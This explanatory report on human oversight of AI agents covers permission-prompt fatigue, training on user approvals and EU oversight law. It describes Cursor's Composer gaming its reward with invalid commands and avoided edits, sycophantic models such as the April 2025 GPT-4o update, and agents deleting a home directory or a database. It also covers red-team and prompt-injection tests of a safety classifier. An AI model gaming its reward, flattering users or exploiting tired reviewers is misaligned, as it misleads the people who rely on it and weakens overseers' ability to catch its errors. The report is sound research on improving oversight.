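Yet 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Some respondents probably overestimate their own care. People are also likely to protect their own files better than a stranger's test environment. Neither survey included observations of people responding to prompts, so we can't tell from them how much each explanation contributes.

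Watching developers work on their own projects would give better evidence, but little research has done this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight has mostly been conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial tasks, and has only begun to examine how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

### Prompts, plans and finished work

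Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that, just as it couldn't distinguish Reviewers A and B, who each accepted 97% of outputs. The 3% of prompts that users reject may well exceed the share of commands that are dangerous.

The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

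Claude Code users approve nearly every command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan is short, comes early in the work, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. To judge a command, the user has to work out what a line of code will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer less information than a plan or a preview of changes to a file.

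This is a good argument for asking people to review plans, but the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have remembered something they forgot to mention. To measure detection, an experimenter would have to plant a harmful step in some of the plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

Plans don't reveal every danger either. In one incident collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" also stands for the home directory. A plan to delete the file would have looked fine. Grigorev's database was a similar case. The plan to remove duplicate resources was sensible, but the agent used an old record to carry it out, and that caused the harm. Reviewing plans can catch an agent that has misunderstood the job, but to catch a bad command,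 someone or something still has to examine its effects.

People who review an agent's steps afterwards can still miss its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, but the cart contained only two.

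The log was part of the agent's output, so reading it did not verify the agent's work. People in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were very small, but higher confidence without higher accuracy is a bad sign for a review tool.

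People can at least test finished code. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 35 cases, a participant's checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those the participant saw the evidence and didn't realize what it meant.

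Skill in Python seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and people who know more Python may differ in other ways. Still, this is some of the more direct evidence that people who are better at a task are also better at checking an AI's attempt at it.

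### More automatic approval, more interruptions

People change how they supervise agents as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used usage data to track this among Claude Code users. The main figures are in jc-aiwiki's summary, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
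| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users use automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The rise in interruptions suggests that they have replaced many unproductive checks with fewer, better-aimed ones, which would be a sensible response to prompts that almost never reveal a problem. However, they could miss a dangerous action because they have stopped looking at each one.

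Users could interrupt agents more often without becoming more vigilant, though. Once they turn off approval prompts, they can no longer correct the agent by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt it instead.

The reasons people give for interrupting agents only partly support the more favorable interpretation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a poor approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most interruptions therefore seem to keep the agent on task, which is real supervision but different from catching dangerous actions.

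Catching a mistake by interrupting the agent is also difficult. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder before the user has time to read the command. The longest turns exceed 45 minutes, and few people will watch all of that. Interrupting works best against mistakes that build up slowly or that the user can undo.

The comparison between new and experienced users has two further weaknesses. The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more than most from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people eventually changing a setting they had never liked.

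In August, Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

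This result agrees with the experiment and concerns people's own work, but users chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, and if users follow that advice, sessions with manual approval will include more of the work in which a mistake is serious. The percentages also depend on which sessions get flagged. Suppose that in every 10,000 sessions, each mode produced ten seriously harmful ones, but the safety systems flagged 160 sessions with manual approval and 400 with the classifier, the rest of them for minor problems. Seriously harmful sessions would then make up about 6% and 2.5% of those flagged, close to the published figures, although serious harm was equally common in both modes.

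## How users' approvals shape what AI is trained and built to do

When a user approves an agent's command, the command runs. The company that makes the agent may also record the approval and use it to train a later model or to decide how often the product should ask for approval. An approval given without checking can therefore affect people who never saw the output.

### From a rating to a trained model

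Companies usually build a chatbot from a model that has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. They then train it towards outputs that people rate highly, choose or accept, which is preference training. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People rate outputs, or choose the better of two.
2. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict those judgments.
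3. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers use a reward model because the third step takes far more ratings than people could supply. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that training might reward: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts that the person will think so. Developers want correct answers, but they collect people's judgments and train on the reward model's predictions of those judgments. If raters overlook subtle errors, the reward model learns not to penalize them.

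Approval is seldom the only training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several others, including whether answers are correct, are safe and follow the company's written rules for its models. Companies also train on examples generated from such rules, although *Who's in Charge?* describes human feedback as still central.

Some products do without a reward model. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it directly on what users accepted and rejected. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

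0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's Tab model does best by showing a suggestion only when there is more than a 25% chance that the user will accept it. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting model to September 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Programmers probably welcomed that, but the reward does not distinguish a correct edit from one that looked correct to someone in the middle of typing.

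### What an approval is worth when few people check

Suppose a reviewer checks an output with probability v, and a check catches an error, if there is one, with probability d. The reviewer rejects an output only when a check finds an error. The reviewer therefore always approves a correct output and approves a wrong one with probability 1 − vd, so being correct raises the chance of approval by only vd.

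| | Chance of checking (v) | Chance that a check finds the error (d) | Wrong outputs approved | Advantage of being right (vd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 44% | 0.56 |
| Tired reviewer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.10 |

If nothing else influenced approval, training on the tired reviewer's judgments would still favor right answers. It would need more of those judgments, but a company with 400 million requests a day has plenty. Training can favor wrong answers when people also approve of other things, such as an agreeable tone. Suppose both reviewers give 1 point for approval and a bonus of 0.15 for an agreeable tone. A blunt right answer scores 1. An agreeable wrong answer scores an average of 0.59 with the careful reviewer but 1.05 with the tired one, so training on the tired reviewer's scores would favor the agreeable wrong answer.

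Training can also reward a style that discourages checking. If a confident summary led the careful reviewer to check 20% of outputs instead of 80%, the reviewer would approve 86% of wrong outputs instead of 44%. The reviewer approves correct outputs whether or not they are checked, so the summary would raise approvals only by letting more errors through.

More generally, if a share e of a model's outputs are wrong, the reviewer approves a share 1 − evd of all outputs. Halving the error rate, the chance of a check, or the chance that a check succeeds would each raise that share by the same amount. With the careful reviewer and an error rate of 20%, any of these changes would raise approvals from 88.8% to 94.4%, and a developer who sees only the approvals can't tell which one happened.

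Real reviewers also reject some right outputs, so the advantage of being right falls to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Reviewers A and B each accepted 97% of 1,000 outputs, but the advantage is 0.60 for A and 0.01 for B. A model trained on B's approvals would learn almost nothing about being right.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

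Users' approval influenced the update twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. Before the release, it ran an A/B test to compare the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

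OpenAI had good reason to play down this failure, so its account is good evidence that approval misled it about whether to release the model. The effect on training is less certain because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI reported no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

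The episode also differs from careless checking, because some people who gave the model a thumbs-up may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That focus is a problem even when users know what they are approving.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

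Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to use it again (13% more likely in the live chats). After the live chats, people whose chatbot had endorsed their actions were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In one experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its replies swayed them just as much.

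The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), shows that the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A user who was only half at fault could fairly consider this bad advice. The results show that people prefer endorsement to condemnation, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice. The "dependence" in the title refers only to participants' stated willingness to return after one conversation. Nobody tested whether they had become worse at handling conflicts alone.

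Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This result would be expected if preference training had made models too agreeable, but testing only finished models can't show which stage of training was responsible.

### High ratings for harmful conversations

The participants in those experiments were paid volunteers, whereas *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that ordinary users had chosen to rate. An AI model looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave the user with false beliefs, or that the user was handing moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Conversations where this potential was moderate or severe had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

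Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when users had sent messages that Claude wrote and that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. This fits the simple model of approval, since people can't lower a rating because of an error they haven't noticed.

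The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious Claude. Even so, a company that trained directly on these ratings would reward some conversations that misled people.

The same study tested whether a real preference model has this bias. The researchers had one AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, write 3,600 conversations that might invite disempowering replies. They selected the 360 that drew such replies most often in a trial, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer each one 32 times. They then took samples of different sizes from these answers and kept the one in each sample that a preference model scored highest. If the preference model had favored disempowering answers, their share of the kept answers would have risen with sample size, but it hardly changed. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to score helpful,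 honest and harmless answers highly, neither rewarded disempowerment much nor discouraged it. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, but the result counts against assuming that users' preferences carry over directly to the finished model.

### A disputed experiment from 2024

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

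| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, with a reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The programming experiment shows how the effect might arise. Evaluators tended to write two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Afterwards, its faulty programs often passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read, so people relied more on those tests.

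In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result by making the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The ICLR Blogposts version adds that they aren't questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. So the incentive is fairly uncontroversial, but the table is poor evidence of how strongly it affects models in ordinary training.

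### How approvals changed Claude Code

Approvals can also influence a product without anyone training a model on them. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions, would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. On October 22 it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

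Anthropic gave habitual approval as one of its reasons. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many also write allow-rules, which are standing instructions to run certain commands without asking. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so in this respect it is stricter than the users' own settings.

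The safety case rests mainly on the study in which the classifier blocked far more planted commands than professional testers did. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to devise attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of the protection against these attacks came from the models themselves rather than the classifier.

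The commercial case for auto mode is that people get more done. Among business customers who adopted it, users submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. If he had needed to approve each action, he would have had to stay up. The 25% may overstate the benefit, because keen users are more likely to adopt auto mode and might have submitted more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

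If users approve nearly everything, prompts waste their time and protect them little, so there are both safety and commercial reasons to show fewer. A company that sells longer-running agents benefits from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Inferring what users want from what they approve is harder to justify. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission tools should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. Someone who allows all Python commands after the fiftieth prompt may just be tired of prompts. A company could instead take high approval rates as a sign that its prompts are badly designed and try to improve them.

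Users can still choose to review actions themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto does so whenever he works on production infrastructure, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. He can do this because he knows which work is dangerous. Someone who has only used auto mode will have seen fewer of the commands they could learn this from.

### A loop with missing links

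Mitchell and colleagues argue that training and weak oversight could reinforce each other. When a tired reviewer approves outputs without examining them and the developer treats those approvals as success, training favors confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People then examine the outputs even less. This can happen without any developer intending it. An agent could also learn which failures its users tend to notice and avoid only those. Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential", and the evidence for its links is uneven.

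| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check less as a system proves reliable | Shown in flight simulators; for AI agents, mainly surveys and usage data |
| People approve of outputs that please them, even misleading ones | Shown for advice from chatbots, but not for agents' plans and commands |
| Developers train on users' approvals | Shown by OpenAI's and Cursor's own accounts |
| This training makes outputs more pleasing or harder to check | Supported by the GPT-4o update; the most direct experiment is in dispute |
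| As people check less, each new model gets worse in this way | Inferred |
| The new models make people check even less | Inferred |

The last two links would make the bias grow with each new version. Without them, preference training might still leave models somewhat too agreeable, but the problem would not keep getting worse. The GPT-4o update was a single step, and OpenAI reversed it within days.

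Researchers could test whether training on tired reviewers' approvals makes a model's errors harder to catch. They would train one copy of a model on approvals from fresh reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then measure how many of each copy's errors new people catch. For agents already in use, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

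Cursor may be the best place to look for such a loop, because it now trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses too. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a loop, if one existed, could repeat several times a day.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has already learned to game its reward. Cursor used to discard cases in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the agent's behavior and changed the reward before the agent stopped making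 most of its edits.

These cases show that training can produce models that exploit a gap in the reward, and that developers can catch this when it affects a metric they monitor. Neither exploit depended on users missing errors. One that did would raise approvals, but so would a real improvement, so developers couldn't tell the two apart from approvals alone.

### What pushes the other way

Developers can avoid the problem wherever a computer can check the answer, because a test suite checks its thousandth program as thoroughly as its first. In the simple model, suppose half the training signal comes from tests that catch 90% of errors and half from the tired reviewer. Correct answers then have an advantage of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, close to the 0.56 they have with the careful reviewer.

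Automatic tests help most in mathematics and programming, and only with errors that they cover. Models can also game automatic measures, for example by splitting code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity score. And a test can show that a command deletes a database correctly, but not whether the user wanted it deleted.

Later feedback can correct a hasty approval. Cursor records whether an agent's edits remain in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, training on users' responses made edits about 2% more likely to persist and dissatisfied messages about 3% less common. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done will complain. This is plausible for a program that crashes the next morning, but much less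 so for a security hole that goes unnoticed for a year or advice that leaves someone wrongly convinced they were right in a quarrel.

Another option is to have AI models rate the outputs, since they don't get tired after 50 prompts and developers can have them apply written principles. But an AI rater that learned from human ratings may share people's blind spots, and the preference model in *Who's in Charge?* did little to discourage disempowering answers. Mitchell and colleagues see the move to AI feedback as a further reason for concern, because it gives people less chance to correct a model. That is a fair worry about human control in general, but AI feedback should help with the narrower problem of careless approvals, because developers would rely on fewer of them.

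Expert raters with enough time can raise both v and d, but they are too expensive to rate everything. A company also has to act on what they notice. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to users who liked it.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Sycophancy tests are valuable because a model can't pass them by pleasing users. The Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used could serve as such a test, since each comes with a verdict that doesn't depend on whether the post's writer liked the model's answer.

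A test of whether a model sides with people in quarrels won't detect an agent whose plans have become too easy to skim. To detect that, a developer would have to test the reviewers as well as the model, by planting errors in the work of the old and new versions and comparing how many the reviewers catch in each.

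## What keeps people checking

Companies that plant errors to test their reviewers do so by choice. The EU's AI Act will soon make human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. But neither of its two main articles on oversight sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or a way to measure that share.

### What European law requires

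Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
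- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Deployers, the organizations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them in that work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

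These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies missing two deadlines for the technical standards. By October they had published one standard, on quality management. The law presumes that a company following the standards complies, so they may largely determine what "effectively" means.

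Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize how the law divides responsibility. Providers have to make overseers aware of automation bias, but deployers control many of its causes, such as how many cases each person must handle in a day. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since people whom Skitka taught about automation bias followed fewer false instructions but missed just as many problems that the aid didn't flag. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to reflect such research and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

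The two-person rule is more promising, if "separately" means that the two people work independently. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. Skitka's two-person crews, who worked side by side, did no better than people working alone.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms. An agency that could never get approval to use a crude risk score on its own may get it by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the official then fails to catch the score's errors, the public is no safer, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

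Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Agencies would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

His first claim is too broad. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and people in Yan's experiment blocked most of an assistant's unrequested actions. His second claim depends only on a weaker premise, that policymakers expect more from overseers than overseers deliver. This seems likely when nobody has measured what overseers deliver.

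One reply is that oversight can work if organizations design it properly and test it. Gaube and colleagues treat its effectiveness as depending on the people, the technology and the organization together, so a bad result may be a reason to change the interface or the staffing instead of abandoning oversight. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. Green also wants evidence that oversight works. The remaining dispute is over what should happen when an agency has none, and Green would not let such an agency use the algorithm.

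A large experiment gives his critique some support. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

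These overseers didn't simply defer to the AI. They followed its advice in about 55% of cases, and the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, described them as having "largely ignored" it. If each decision was a choice between two candidates, someone who ignored the AI would agree with it about half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2025) instead stressed that people follow fair and unfair systems equally, and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough.

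Discrimination is also unusually hard to catch one case at a time. An AI that recommends a man over a woman may be right about those two people. An auditor can find the pattern by comparing hundreds of recommendations, but a loan officer with one file can't. The result therefore supports adding audits more than it supports removing the loan officer, who may still notice that an applicant's income is wrong.

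### Asking for an answer first

Designers can try to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal, helped by a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

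Professionals reacted less favorably in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI's advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Surprisingly, the task did not take them longer.

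If committing to an answer first only makes people more reluctant to change their minds, it will do more harm than good with an accurate system. Suppose it leads a reviewer to reject an extra 5% of all outputs, whether correct or not. With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer catches two or three more errors and rejects 47 or 48 more correct outputs. That would be worthwhile only if missing an error did at least about 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. Buçinca's participants may have become better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, but the radiologists' results look more like a change of threshold.

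The method is also impractical in some jobs. A radiologist can form a view of an image in a minute, but a programmer who first worked out every command an agent should run would have done most of the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues note a side benefit of writing down a first answer, which is that it creates a record. An employer could use it to see how often people abandon correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, which it couldn't learn from final decisions alone.

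*Confirmation bias* (2025), a more recent pair of experiments, gives less reason for optimism. People judged answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. None of the simple procedures tested gave an overall advantage, though showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong. In the second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching the question online, even when those answers were wrong. Verifying answers against outside evidence protects people poorly if they look mainly for evidence that the AI is right.

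### Explanations and checkpoints

An AI's explanations can make its wrong answers more persuasive, even though they should help people see its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with people who judged the tone of product reviews or answered questions from a law-school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Its recommendations improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

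Explanations did help in the maze experiments, because they made the AI's suggestion easy to check. By contrast, highlighting the word "delicious" in a review gives a reason for calling the review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer was being sarcastic.

Another approach is to make the software stop until a person approves. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review the scientific literature. At three mandatory checkpoints, a researcher must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include, and sign off the final report. Sixty-three people, mostly researchers and students, tried it for about 15 minutes and filled in a questionnaire.

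Users liked the system, rating its usability at 3.78 out of 5 on average. But 22 of them (35%) reported high trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Those who expected to save more time also tended to trust unchecked output more (a correlation of 0.30). However, 70% wanted more chances to intervene manually, so many users did not see the stops as a nuisance.

The study can't show whether the checkpoints worked, because everyone had them, nobody completed a full review, and the study didn't record whether people checked anything. Some participants may also have read "additional" to mean checks beyond the checkpoints, in which case high trust would be less worrying. The system's design does show that a mandatory checkpoint can require very little, since a single confirmation was enough to pass each one. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more at the stages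 where an error would do most damage, for example by making the researcher open a cited paper and confirm a specific claim. The researcher would then at least see the outside evidence, though this step would take longer and might be less popular.

### Why more prompts can mean less safety

Because of approval fatigue, a reviewer who is asked to approve more actions may catch fewer dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for AI agents. A screening program gives each proposed action a risk score and refers the high-scoring ones to a person. The person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

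reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and C is 25. The figures below use Turan's curve but are otherwise made up.

| Who reviews what | Dangerous actions referred | Average chance of catching one | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reviews all 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 |
| One person reviews the 50 riskiest | 8 | 87% | 7.0 |
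| One person reviews 50 at random | 2.5 | 87% | 2.2 |
| Four people review 50 each | 10 | 87% | 8.7 |

Reviewing a quarter of the actions catches nearly twice as many dangerous ones as reviewing everything, because the reviewer is still alert when the dangerous ones appear. This depends on the screening. In this example, the 50 selected actions must include at least five of the ten dangerous ones to beat full review. If the program picked actions at random, the tired reviewer who saw all 200 would do better, since even a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action is better than no chance. When mistakes are costly enough to justify the wages, hiring more reviewers is better than either approach.

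Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labeled actions, which an AI model and some fixed rules had scored for risk.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The exact shares don't apply to ordinary work. Turan chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, so any sensible policy would refer most of them. Where dangerous actions are rare and the screening is good, the best share to refer could be a few percent. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and notes that the result follows from that assumption. A real reviewer might recover after a break, and might be far from perfect at the start, since Anthropic's testers caught only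 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

It is also not always clear which actions a screening program should refer. Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers, and the cautious one considered 45 of them safe while the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. The reviewers were simulated, but real managers also differ in how much risk they accept, so someone has to decide whose standard the program applies.

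### Rules that people write in advance

Users could avoid some approval prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. A second group had to approve every action, and a third had to approve only those that an AI model had flagged.

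| | Approved every action | Approved flagged actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

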